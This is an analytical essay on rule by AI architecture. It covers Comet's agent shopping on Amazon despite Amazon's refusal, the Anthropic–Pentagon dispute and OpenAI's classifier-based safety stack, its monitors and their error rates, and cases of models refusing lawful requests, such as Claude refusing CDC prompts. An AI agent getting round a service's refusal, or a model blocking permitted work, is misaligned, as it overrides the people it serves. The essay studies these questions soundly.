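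Comet is a counterexample to the strong form of this claim, because the agent could still shop on Amazon after Amazon had refused to allow it. Amazon cooperated only in the mechanical sense that its computers accepted each order. They did so because the orders came from a customer's computer and account, and a seller cannot refuse an agent's orders if it cannot recognize them as such.

The claim holds much better for agents that use a seller's API, because Yangtze can require a key from each agent's operator and cancel it. Desai and Riedl argue that agents that use the screen instead would still have to meet requirements such as authentication. But Comet's user had already met that requirement by logging in. Amazon could use agent IDs to recognize that a program was clicking, but only if Perplexity had a reason to use them.

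Desai and Riedl also cite an older example, in which the delivery company Grubhub allegedly listed restaurants without their permission, leading to delayed orders and complaints. Grubhub agreed to pay $25 million to settle claims that it had misled customers, restaurants and drivers. They use the case to show that middlemen have to work with sellers, but it also shows that a middleman can start without them. The correction here came from law enforcement rather than from the restaurants' power to refuse.

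Sellers can still block agents themselves. On September 20 Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Constantin reports that Muse's users saw a notice that an unauthorized agent was breaking Amazon's terms. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself either, so Amazon must have found another way to recognize it. Such a block may last only until the agent's maker changes something, but a seller can impose it without a court order, whereas the injunction against Perplexity never took effect.

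Amazon understandably wants to decide who shops in its store, but it also has a commercial interest in doing so. It told reporters that agents bypass its personalized recommendations, which help it sell products. Desai and Riedl also cite a January 2026 news report about online retailers who objected when Amazon's own AI shopping tool scraped their sites.

The move to contract law shifts the dispute toward users, who agreed to Amazon's terms when they opened their accounts. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the ruling alongside McCarthy, fears that if Perplexity is not responsible, users could face serious legal exposure for failing to check whether each site permits their software. He also sees why the law might enforce a site owner's clearly stated wishes. Amazon may still be able to hold Perplexity liable, since Ticketmaster won a 2007 case on several legal theories against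 a company whose software helped brokers buy up tickets. If it can't, it can still close the accounts of customers who use Comet, but it would lose those shoppers.

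## Did architecture hold in the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic?

When the US military used Anthropic's model Claude on classified networks, Anthropic had no power comparable to Amazon's ability to close the account of a shopper who breaks its terms. In early 2026, Anthropic and the military fell out over limits that existed only as contract terms. OpenAI then reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and said its limits would hold better because it had built them into the deployment. The public evidence supports the general idea that a developer can enforce a limit more easily if it runs the software, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's limits have held.

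### From the January memo to the exclusion

Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other contractors' platforms. Judge Rita Lin recounts the arrangement in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's usage policy allowed the Pentagon to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these restrictions as a danger at the time. While they were in place, it granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and later awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

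In fall 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on another of its platforms and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the Trump administration's title for the defense secretary), issued a memo making this general policy. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), a scholar of government procurement law, explains that the memo gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Tillipman also draws attention to a broader instruction to "utilize models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

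Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If Amodei is right about the law, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would still allow the surveillance that worried him most.

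On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

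Formal designations under two laws followed in early March. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. Tillipman cites reports that the military was still using Claude in operations in Iran when Hegseth announced the ban.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its deal within hours of Hegseth's statement. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) argues that other developers had relied mainly on usage policies for national security work, and that OpenAI's limits are easier to enforce for three reasons. The models run only in the cloud, so the Pentagon can't install them on weapons. OpenAI runs the safety stack and can update its classifiers. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances stay "in the loop". The company also says it will not supply models without safety training.

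OpenAI has published parts of the contract but not the whole text. The published wording is narrower than the "red lines" that OpenAI says it protects:

| OpenAI's red line | Published contract wording |
|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing legal authorities; since March 2, no intentional domestic surveillance |
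| No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent direction of such weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over of high-stakes decisions that the same authorities reserve for a person |

In the second row, for example, the Pentagon could widen what the contract allows by changing its own policy on human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published excerpts give a date of January 2023 for the main Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, but they contain no general clause that freezes the other rules. Tillipman points out that outsiders can't judge how such a freeze would work without the full agreement.

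The March 2 amendments bar the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking people with personal data bought from companies. Covering purchased data closes a gap, because a ban on unlawful surveillance may not cover information that anyone can buy. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

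Tillipman finds two weaknesses in the new wording. It begins with "consistent with applicable laws", which may make the ban depend on the government's own reading of those laws. The word "intentionally" also leaves room for surveillance as a by-product. If an analyst asked a model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and the answer included detailed profiles of 40 Americans, the Pentagon could say that it never set out to monitor them. A definition of domestic surveillance that covered such foreseeable results would help, but the published text doesn't include one.

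### Does the cloud keep a model out of weapons?

OpenAI says that fully autonomous weapons would require "edge deployment", meaning the model runs on the weapon or on a device near it. This claim has some merit, because an enemy can jam a drone's radio, and a drone that has to find its target afterwards can't reach a data center. If the Pentagon has no copy of the model outside the cloud, it can't use the model to build that kind of weapon.

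But a rule about where a model runs doesn't limit what other machines do with its answers. Anthropic reportedly saw the line between cloud and device as a gradient. For example, several drones could send pictures to a data center, where a large model picks out a vehicle as a target. Ordinary software then passes the coordinates to one of the drones, and a small program on board steers it there. The large model has chosen the target while running only in the cloud. This works as long as the connection holds and a delay of a few seconds is acceptable.

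Part of that sequence already exists. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that Claude was generating proposed targets in the Iran campaign through Palantir's Maven Smart System. The main difference from an autonomous weapon is that a person decides whether to fire. The military could remove that person, or give them two seconds per target, without changing where the model runs.

Cloud-only deployment rules out one important design, a weapon that carries its own copy of the model, and makes others less reliable in battle. OpenAI's statement that it is "confident" its models can't power autonomous weapons therefore also depends on the rest of the arrangement. Cloud-only deployment gives even less protection against mass surveillance, because data centers routinely search huge collections of data.

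Cloud hosting alone also doesn't put the developer in control. Outside cloud companies helped test Claude Gov before the Pentagon approved it, but Anthropic could not see or stop what the military did with it afterwards. Who runs the checks around the model matters more, and OpenAI says it runs those checks.

### When the safety stack blocks a lawful use

OpenAI says its deployment architecture will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. This is hard for a classifier to verify in the case of surveillance, because an analyst with legal authority and one without it could submit the same request about phone records.

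Even an accurate classifier would leave a lot of work for people. Suppose the military sends a million requests a month and 100 of them cross a red line. A classifier that catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others would flag 95 forbidden requests and about 1,000 permitted ones, so only about one flag in 12 would be correct. If the classifier only reports requests, somebody would have to investigate nearly 1,100 cases a month. If it blocks them, it would also stop about 1,000 permitted requests.

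Each of those blocks could cause a dispute, because the contract lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". Tillipman asks which provision controls if the safety stack blocks a lawful use. The published text supports two answers. The "AI System" might include its safety stack, in which case the Pentagon bought a product that sometimes refuses lawful requests. Or the permission might take precedence, and OpenAI would have to lift the block. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over the stack, which favors the first answer, but that phrase comes from its description of the deal, not from the contract language it has published.

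The January memo supports the second answer. Tillipman interprets its line about models "free from usage policy constraints" as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. A draft clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, would go further and forbid AI systems from refusing to conduct analyses because of a vendor's discretionary policies.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, does not seem to expect to win many such disputes. According to Tillipman, he told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also predicted that at least one competitor, probably xAI, would offer to do whatever the military wanted.

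The one documented case of a built-in limit getting in the government's way came in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude and it refused some of the agency's prompts. Judge Lin found that Anthropic worked promptly with its partners and the government to fix this. The fix was right, because a health agency needs to discuss diseases. Yet the government's lawyers later cited the incident repeatedly in court against Anthropic, so a vendor might reasonably fear that even an unintended error by its classifier will be used against it.

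### Regulation by contract

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the agreement. Tillipman doubts this would help much. Under ordinary federal procurement rules, a contractor in a dispute usually has to keep working and seek relief later, mostly in money. Many AI deals seem to use a more flexible form called an "other transaction" agreement, in which the parties have only the dispute procedures they negotiated. OpenAI has not said which form it signed. In either case, the forbidden use would already have happened, and termination would also end the permitted uses.

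The government might not accept termination. Tillipman cites the *Post*'s report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act also suggests this. OpenAI's safety stack might be vulnerable to a similar order, because OpenAI can update its classifiers and so could be told to switch them off.

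Tillipman calls the wider practice "regulation by contract". Officials negotiate separate terms with each vendor, largely out of public view, and the terms bind only those who signed. Congress could instead hold a public debate and set rules on military AI that bind every company and every future administration. In her view, procurement law was never designed to settle questions about domestic surveillance or lethal targeting. Her criticism applies whether the government or the company gets its preferred terms. Whether a private firm should be able to veto a lawful military use is a separate question.

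She nevertheless thinks the safety stack may be OpenAI's most meaningful protection, because it could stop a forbidden use as it happens. That seems right even if the Pentagon can eventually have a block removed. Officials could violate a usage policy without telling anyone at OpenAI, but to get past a working block they would have to ask the company for a change, and someone there could then object or resign.

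### What can cleared staff do?

OpenAI's third safeguard is its people. Engineers who work alongside military users can learn what the models are being used for, which a classifier can't determine from a single prompt. But OpenAI has not explained what "in the loop" means. It could mean that a researcher approves sensitive uses beforehand, reviews a sample of them afterwards, or just helps improve the system. Altman's remark about operational decisions makes prior approval unlikely. Staff with clearances can't freely discuss classified work with colleagues who lack them, so employees who saw a problem might be unable to explain it to those who could withdraw the model.

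Asking how a model is being used can also hurt a vendor. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the court's opinion at length, describes an example from the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Media reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of its technology. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would cause its software to stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use, but the Pentagon still gave the reported inquiry as one of its reasons for excluding the company.

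### The "kill switch" that Anthropic said it lacked

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic answered in court that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". It presented evidence, which the government did not rebut in Lin's court, that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once it hands it over. The model doesn't change on its own. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before anyone uses it. Anthropic also can't read the military's prompts.

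Other accounts, which credited Anthropic with classifiers and engineers on the classified networks, conflict with its court filings less than they seem to. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitor could not block anything. Engineers can likewise help a customer use a model without being able to stop it.

| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
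|---|---|---|
| Who runs the checks around the model | The monitor records scores on the government's side | OpenAI |
| What the developer can see | Neither prompts nor risk scores | Enough to verify its red lines, according to OpenAI |
| Whether the developer can stop a use | No | Probably, through its classifiers, but its right to do so is unclear |
| Basis for these statements | Evidence in court that the government did not rebut | OpenAI's own post and excerpts from the contract |

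If both columns are accurate, OpenAI is right that its arrangement is easier to enforce. Lin describes Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon as "a purely contractual limit". Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked in March. He was writing about a competitor just after losing the government's business. No outsider has been able to test the safety layer.

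Training was the one technical means of influence Anthropic kept. It trained Claude Gov to follow human values and intentions more reliably, and could train the next version differently. This is not a kill switch, but it became important in the second court case.

### Two courts, two definitions of risk

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, as Congress required. On August 27 Lin set aside the first designation. The law behind it defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage, maliciously tamper with or otherwise subvert a national security system. Anthropic had openly refused a contract term and had no access to the models after delivery. By the time of the ruling, the government had accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and was basing its case mainly on a loss of trust.

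Lin did not believe that explanation. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed using Anthropic's new Mythos model in sensitive work. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

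Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Commanders do need to know whether a tool will keep working, but Anthropic had reserved that control only in its contract, and a contract term can't stop software in the middle of an operation.

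The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit took the uncertainty more seriously. On September 25, in No. 26-1049, it voted 2–1 to uphold the second designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, whose definition is broader. According to Bot Mutiny, Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion held that the act covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, even without a bad motive.

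On this reading, the model's trained restrictions were part of the risk. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have no kill switch, but reasoned that the company still shapes Claude's behavior in each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Katsas had raised this point at the May hearing, where, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), he said that AI three months from now "will be totally different from the AI of today". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also feared "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

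The point about new versions is the strongest part of the opinion. The Pentagon will need better models, and its tests can't reveal how a model will respond to every prompt. But that is true of every developer's models. Anthropic was different because it refused to accept the contract term. The majority acknowledged this when it rejected the free speech claim, holding that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a term it considered essential, not for its views on regulation.

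Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" appears in the act beside words such as "sabotage" and so should cover only deceptive and intentionally subversive conduct. In her view, Congress did not mean to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

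Her warning is also relevant to OpenAI, although the court did not rule on its agreement. A company that runs live classifiers can deny a function much faster than one that has to train a new model. If the majority's definition stands, the classifiers that make OpenAI's limits enforceable could also be a reason to call the company a supply chain risk. That is unlikely for now because OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes," but a serious dispute over a blocked request could change this.

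The government also had a milder option. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued at the hearing that the government could simply not buy a model that didn't meet its needs. The majority answered that the Secretary could make "a clean break" instead of examining each contractor's use of Claude. This is a fair answer for contractors whose systems depend on Claude, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon needed to label Anthropic a security risk to stop buying from it directly.

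The rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Her order also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. The September ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

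### What public pressure changed

Norms affected OpenAI's contract faster than any court did. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store. Altman acknowledged that the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The amendments came three days after the deal. Tillipman attributes them to this backlash rather than to any formal legal review, and she finds this a worrying way to write rules on military surveillance.

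Public approval may also have offset some of Anthropic's losses from its refusal. When the D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the designation while the case continued, it cited evidence that Anthropic had gained financially from the dispute, including Amodei's remark to employees that the public saw them as heroes (order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, so the net effect is unclear. The pressure didn't make the Pentagon accept Anthropic's two limits.

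Public pressure also works only on what people can see. Employees and customers could object to the wording OpenAI published in February, but they cannot know whether an analyst has since used the system to search Americans' data.

### What secrecy leaves unknown

The law had the clearest effect in this dispute, mostly on the government's side. A statute let the Pentagon exclude a vendor that insisted on limits, and a court protected that vendor from a much wider ban. The evidence on the other levers is thinner. Trained limits influenced the legal argument, but no public record shows Claude Gov refusing a military request. Anthropic had no runtime limit that could fail, because its monitor could only record scores.

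Outsiders don't know basic facts about OpenAI's runtime limits, including who operates the cloud where the models run, whether the classifiers can block a request or only flag it, how often anyone acts on a flag, and whether the Pentagon can demand an exception. The unpublished parts of the contract might contain some of these facts. Establishing others would require logs of classified work, which even OpenAI's staff may be unable to read without clearance.

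Much of what is public about Anthropic's arrangement came out because the company sued and had to show a court what it could and couldn't do. OpenAI has had no such dispute with the Pentagon, so the main evidence for its safety stack is still the company's own description of it.

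## Is rule by architecture legitimate?

Even if OpenAI's safety stack works as the company describes, a critic could ask what right a private firm has to decide how a government uses a lawful product. Developers make similar decisions for millions of ordinary users, who never negotiate a contract. A developer can train its model to avoid a topic without telling anybody, whereas a legislature that wanted to ban conversation about that topic would have to debate the ban and defend it in court.

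### Who gave the developer authority?

Mulligan and Bamberger (2018), in *Saving Governance-By-Design*, examine the deliberate use of technology to promote values such as privacy or security. They find four recurring faults:

- Technological fixes are often too broad, and they adapt poorly when circumstances change.
- They favor one value, or a few, at the expense of others, particularly human rights.
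- Agencies, legislatures and courts often lack the technical expertise to regulate through design.
- Decisions that affect the public often happen in private, or in ways that make a political choice look like a technical necessity.

The last fault is the most serious for a developer's authority because, as Tien warned, people don't argue about a rule if they don't recognize it as one.

Mulligan and Bamberger propose four rules in response, which can be applied to the case where a developer's classifier blocks the hospital nurse's question about a fatal dose of a painkiller. The first rule, to design with modesty and preserve flexibility, would favor letting the hospital relax the block for clinical staff. The second, to privilege human and public rights, would require the developer to consider patients' need for safe treatment as well as the risk of misuse. The third is to have regulators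 with broad authority and technical expertise, so a health agency should be able to examine the block and order a change. The fourth is to keep policymaking public, which would mean hearing from nurses and patients before settling on a rule.

The first rule doesn't suit every limit. An adjustable block on nerve-agent recipes would prevent little harm, because the people most eager to loosen it are the ones it should stop. Adjustable limits make more sense where reasonable people disagree about the right balance than where almost everyone wants to prevent the harm.

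In *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2025) apply their framework to AI. They want designs that make value choices "visible and configurable for deployers and users". They also oppose putting a single new agency in charge of regulating AI, because the few very rich companies it oversaw could easily capture it, and because it would know less about hospitals or schools than the agencies that already regulate them.

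One of their examples shows how the public can take part in a technical decision. The US Census Bureau planned to use differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can identify an individual. It published "demonstration data" showing how different versions would change the figures, so people who relied on those figures could see the effects without reading code. An AI developer could similarly publish examples of what its classifier would block at several thresholds.

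Most of the article's other evidence comes from the Biden administration, where Mulligan worked on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. Such arrangements can also be fragile. President Biden signed his main executive order on AI in October 2023, and the Trump administration revoked it on January 20, 2025. Rules based on a statute are harder to remove. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) invited public comments until July 13 before drafting rules under the state's laws on automated decisions and chatbot safety.

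Developers can reply that they have to choose some design. A model that answers every question about poisons also reflects a choice, and anyone harmed by its answers would have had no more say in that choice than the nurse has in the block. Legitimacy therefore can't require developers to make no rules. But having to choose doesn't justify choosing in secret, or choosing whatever suits the developer best.

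Users can also leave. Someone who finds one chatbot too strict can try a competitor's or download an open-weight model, which gives companies some reason to keep their rules acceptable. This pressure is weaker if all the major developers adopt the same limit, and it doesn't help people who never chose the product, such as job applicants screened by an employer's AI agent.

A third reply is that companies can check governments. In 2016 Apple resisted the FBI's demand for help getting into a locked iPhone after a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society described the dispute as a battle over whether law enforcement, Congress, industry or individuals control software. The courts never gave a final answer because, as Dunlap notes, the Justice Department dropped the case when the FBI gained access to the phone.

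But a government can also act through a company that is able to refuse it. Zittrain (2008), in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*, gives examples from China. Skype's local partner agreed to censor terms such as "Dalai Lama" in text messages, and Google censored its Chinese search service at the government's behest. Such pressure may never produce a published rule that anyone could challenge. So the ability to resist governments is a reason to value independent companies, but it doesn't give them a mandate to govern their users.

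### Does a built-in limit take away moral choice?

A rule could come from a proper authority and still be objectionable because nobody can break it. *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?* (Brownsword, 2006) introduces this problem through Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, in which doctors condition a violent teenager, Alex, against violence. The prison chaplain objects that Alex can no longer make a moral choice. The doctor in charge answers that he cares only about reducing crime. Brownsword broadly agrees with the chaplain, but he rejects the extreme view that it is better for Alex to choose to do wrong than to be conditioned to do right. He thinks the important thing is the chance to do right for the right reason.

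Brownsword then compares two imaginary societies. One uses law, social pressure and markets, so people can still commit crimes. The other prevents all wrongdoing through technology. He objects that the second society's citizens have no say in the rules and cannot choose whether to follow them. He assumes that its rulers mean well, so his objection doesn't depend on abuse of power.

Brownsword considers two compromises. In the first, technology may catch offenders but never prevent an offense. People keep the choice, but if punishment is nearly certain, most will obey out of fear. This compromise also lets people be murdered to preserve the murderer's freedom to choose. In the second, technology prevents only the most serious harms, leaving people free to commit lesser wrongs. The main objection is that this removes moral choice where the reasons for respecting other people are strongest.

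Brownsword reaches no firm conclusion, but the second compromise seems better. He gives the best argument for it, which is that people need to be alive and reasonably safe before they can lead a moral life. For AI, it would support a firm block on help with nerve agents and much lighter limits on help with an insulting letter.

Zittrain worries about what happens to law when enforcement becomes "perfect", meaning thorough. Ordinary law is flexible because police and prosecutors have discretion. An officer can let a driver off with a warning, but a built-in limit applies every time unless somebody programmed an exception. Mistakes also spread further. Zittrain describes a US-sponsored service that helped Iranians get around their government's internet censorship. To keep out pornography, it blocked every site with "ass" in its domain name, including usembassy.state.gov.

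Perfect enforcement also makes bad laws worse. Zittrain cites the law professor William Stuntz, who argues that American judges once used privacy protections to make unpopular laws, such as those against sedition, harder to enforce. Ződi and Bódig note that widespread popular resistance would also make traffic rules almost impossible to enforce. Software doesn't need the public's cooperation. Lessig, quoted by Brownsword, wrote that in a well-implemented system of code "there is no civil disobedience". A Stanford CIS (2010) post gives the example of Rosa Parks, whose refusal to give up her bus seat helped start the Montgomery bus boycott. She could not have refused if the bus had physically enforced segregation.

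Zittrain acknowledges the view that the proper response to a bad law is to repeal it, but points out that many countries have neither democratic lawmaking nor independent courts. He adds that technology built to enforce laws in a free society will work just as well in those countries.

These arguments have less force when the limit restrains software, because Brownsword is concerned with people, and many limits on agents take no moral choice away from anyone. If Orion's software won't spend more than $500, Marla can still buy the speakers herself. Training a model looks more like Alex's treatment, because it changes what the model tends to do. But Alex could already choose between right and wrong before the doctors treated him, and a model has no comparable earlier character for training to override. The arguments would have more force if a model could act for moral reasons of its own, but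 nobody has established that one can.

Other limits affect the user, such as a refusal to help write a threatening letter. The user can still choose whether to write it without the model. The model is like a shopkeeper who declines to sell something, unlike the golf cart that can't leave its path. This difference disappears when the model is the only practical way to act. If a company lets employees change customer records only through an agent, any limit on the agent also limits the employees. The same is true for a disabled person who depends on an agent to use the internet.

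Zittrain's objection can apply even where Brownsword's doesn't. Suppose a clerk in a benefits office accepts a form two days late because the applicant was in the hospital. An agent then replaces the clerk, and its software rejects every late form. That rule doesn't stop any person from choosing between right and wrong, but the applicant no longer has a clerk who can excuse the delay out of mercy.

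### Do engineers change the law when they translate it?

Benefits offices also provide the best evidence that software can apply a rule that no legislature or agency adopted. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) examines the Colorado Benefits Management System, which determined who qualified for programs such as Medicaid (public health coverage) and food stamps. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system.

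One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorized. Another denied it to pregnant women, contrary to federal law. A third cut off food stamps for people with past drug problems, which violated Colorado law. The system also gave food stamps to ineligible people, such as college students who didn't work the required 20 hours a week. It made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. In samples that the state auditor checked, 72 percent of food stamp applications and 41 percent of Medicaid cases had at least one error.

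Human review didn't prevent this. Eligibility workers issued the final decisions, but Citron cites research showing that people tend to trust a computer's answer and search less for evidence against it. Newspapers reported the problem with the cancer rule, yet the state took about two years to fix it. Meanwhile, workers entered fictitious data to get around the system's mistakes.

Citron argues that the programmers were in effect making policy, perhaps unintentionally. An agency gets its power from the legislature and usually has to let the public comment on a new rule. The programmers had no such authority, and nobody could comment on a rule that existed only in code. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) argues that agencies' legitimacy rests on faith in their expertise. That faith is misplaced if the code applies something other than what the experts decided. The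 need to translate policy into code can also influence the law before anyone writes it. Citron reports that technology specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate.

The figure of 900 doesn't show that software is worse than clerks, because it comes without the total number of rules or a comparable count of clerks' mistakes. Citron calls Colorado a worst case, but similar systems in California and Texas also misapplied the law. A 2007 audit in Texas found wrong decisions in four of six food stamp test cases. One advantage of the software was that Citron could identify Colorado's errors from the notes that accompanied each correction, while a clerk's misreadings seldom leave such a list.

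Language models can now do some of the translating, but they can make the same kind of mistake. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked GPT-4 to turn four English rules into a programming language. All four translations ran, but three of them encoded the wrong rule. The first rule told anyone without a tie, and anyone with blond hair, to leave the room. GPT-4 tested its program on four people:

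| Person | Wearing a tie? | Blond? | Should leave? | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Yes | No | No | Leave |
| Bob | No | Yes | Yes | Leave |
| Charlie | No | No | Yes | Leave |
| Diana | Yes | Yes | Yes | Leave |

The program sends everybody out. Three of the four answers are right, so the test appears to pass unless someone checks Alice's row. Another rule required a secretary to record any task that a manager is obliged to perform. GPT-4's program never checked whether the person with the task was a manager, and in one test its output contradicted the expected answer that GPT-4 had written beside it. A third rule said that a satellite must stay more than 200 kilometers from the International Space Station. The program measured distance along the Earth's surface, so it would calculate a distance of zero for a satellite 400 kilometers directly above the station.

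Wiles accepted all three programs at the time and noticed the errors only while preparing the paper. The study covered only four sentences in one session with a January 2024 version of GPT-4, and Wiles was the only judge. Current models would probably do much better, so the result is weak evidence of how often they make such errors. But it does show how a motivated reviewer can miss a wrong rule when the program runs and passes most of the tests.

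A more ambitious reply is to have an agent apply the law directly. Current models can read statutes, so a programmer would not first have to turn the law on Medicaid for cancer patients into conditions. That might well have avoided Colorado's invented income limit, but only if the agent had the current federal and state rules. The agent would also have to read those rules the same way for every applicant, and a model's rulings can vary from run to run. A programmer's mistake at least affects similar cases the same way, and one correction fixes them all.

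The reply also holds only if reading the law well is enough. In Florida's benefits system, a worker decides whether an applicant's circumstances count as a "hardship". A model could make that decision fluently, but the meaning of "hardship" would then depend partly on how a private developer had trained the model. Better models will make fewer mistakes about what a statute says, but that doesn't settle who should decide when the statute leaves room for judgment.

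It would be safer to use models to check the code. An agency could give a model the statute and 1,000 invented applicants, compare its answers with the program's, and send every disagreement to the agency's lawyers. This is close to the division of labor Wiles recommends: "LLMs translate, formal systems verify, humans adjudicate." The check would miss any error that the model and the programmer both made, but it would leave interpretation to the people whose job it is.

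### A test for a built-in rule

These objections don't rule out built-in limits, but they suggest what a legitimate one needs. A rule passes if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. **Authority.** Someone entitled to decide the matter adopted the rule. For a public benefit, that means a legislature or an agency acting under its authority. A company may set lawful rules for its own product if the people affected can realistically refuse the product, or if the rule only prevents a grave harm to others.
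2. **Openness.** Whoever adopted the rule has said publicly what it restricts and why, even if some details of enforcement stay secret.
3. **Room for exceptions.** The people affected can act in some other way or get a human to make an exception, unless the harm is so grave that nobody should be free to cause it.
4. **Accuracy.** Somebody other than the programmer has tested the rule on cases it should block and on cases it should allow.

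Marla's spending cap passes easily if she knows about it and someone has tested it, because the budget is hers and she can still buy things herself. Colorado's income limit for cancer patients fails on authority because no law contained it. A test with one eligible patient would have exposed it. A block on nerve-agent recipes can pass without offering the public any exceptions. If a developer trained its chatbot to avoid criticizing a government at that government's private request, the rule would fail on openness, and users wouldn't know they had a reason to leave.

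The block on the nurse's question is harder to judge. It could be legitimate in a consumer chatbot, because a member of the public can call a pharmacist or a poison center. In a hospital that relies on the model, the same block would be illegitimate if the nurse had no other quick way to get the answer and nobody at the developer answered the hospital's request for an exception.

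## Can people see and contest a rule that is built in?

If a built-in rule blocks a nurse's question, the hospital can ask for an exception only if it knows who imposed the rule. People affected by a built-in rule often can't tell who made it, or even that it exists. Lessig considers this a central danger of governing through code, because voters can't hold a government responsible for a rule they don't attribute to it.

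### *Rust v. Sullivan*

Lessig's main example is a restriction on what doctors could say about abortion. The Reagan administration wanted fewer abortions, but the Constitution, as the Supreme Court then read it, prevented a ban. The administration instead ordered doctors at family planning clinics that received government funding not to discuss abortion as a method of family planning. If a patient asked about it, the doctor was supposed to answer that "the project does not consider abortion an appropriate method of family planning". Patients would probably take this as medical advice and give it more weight than a government poster with the same message. The Supreme Court upheld the order in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991).

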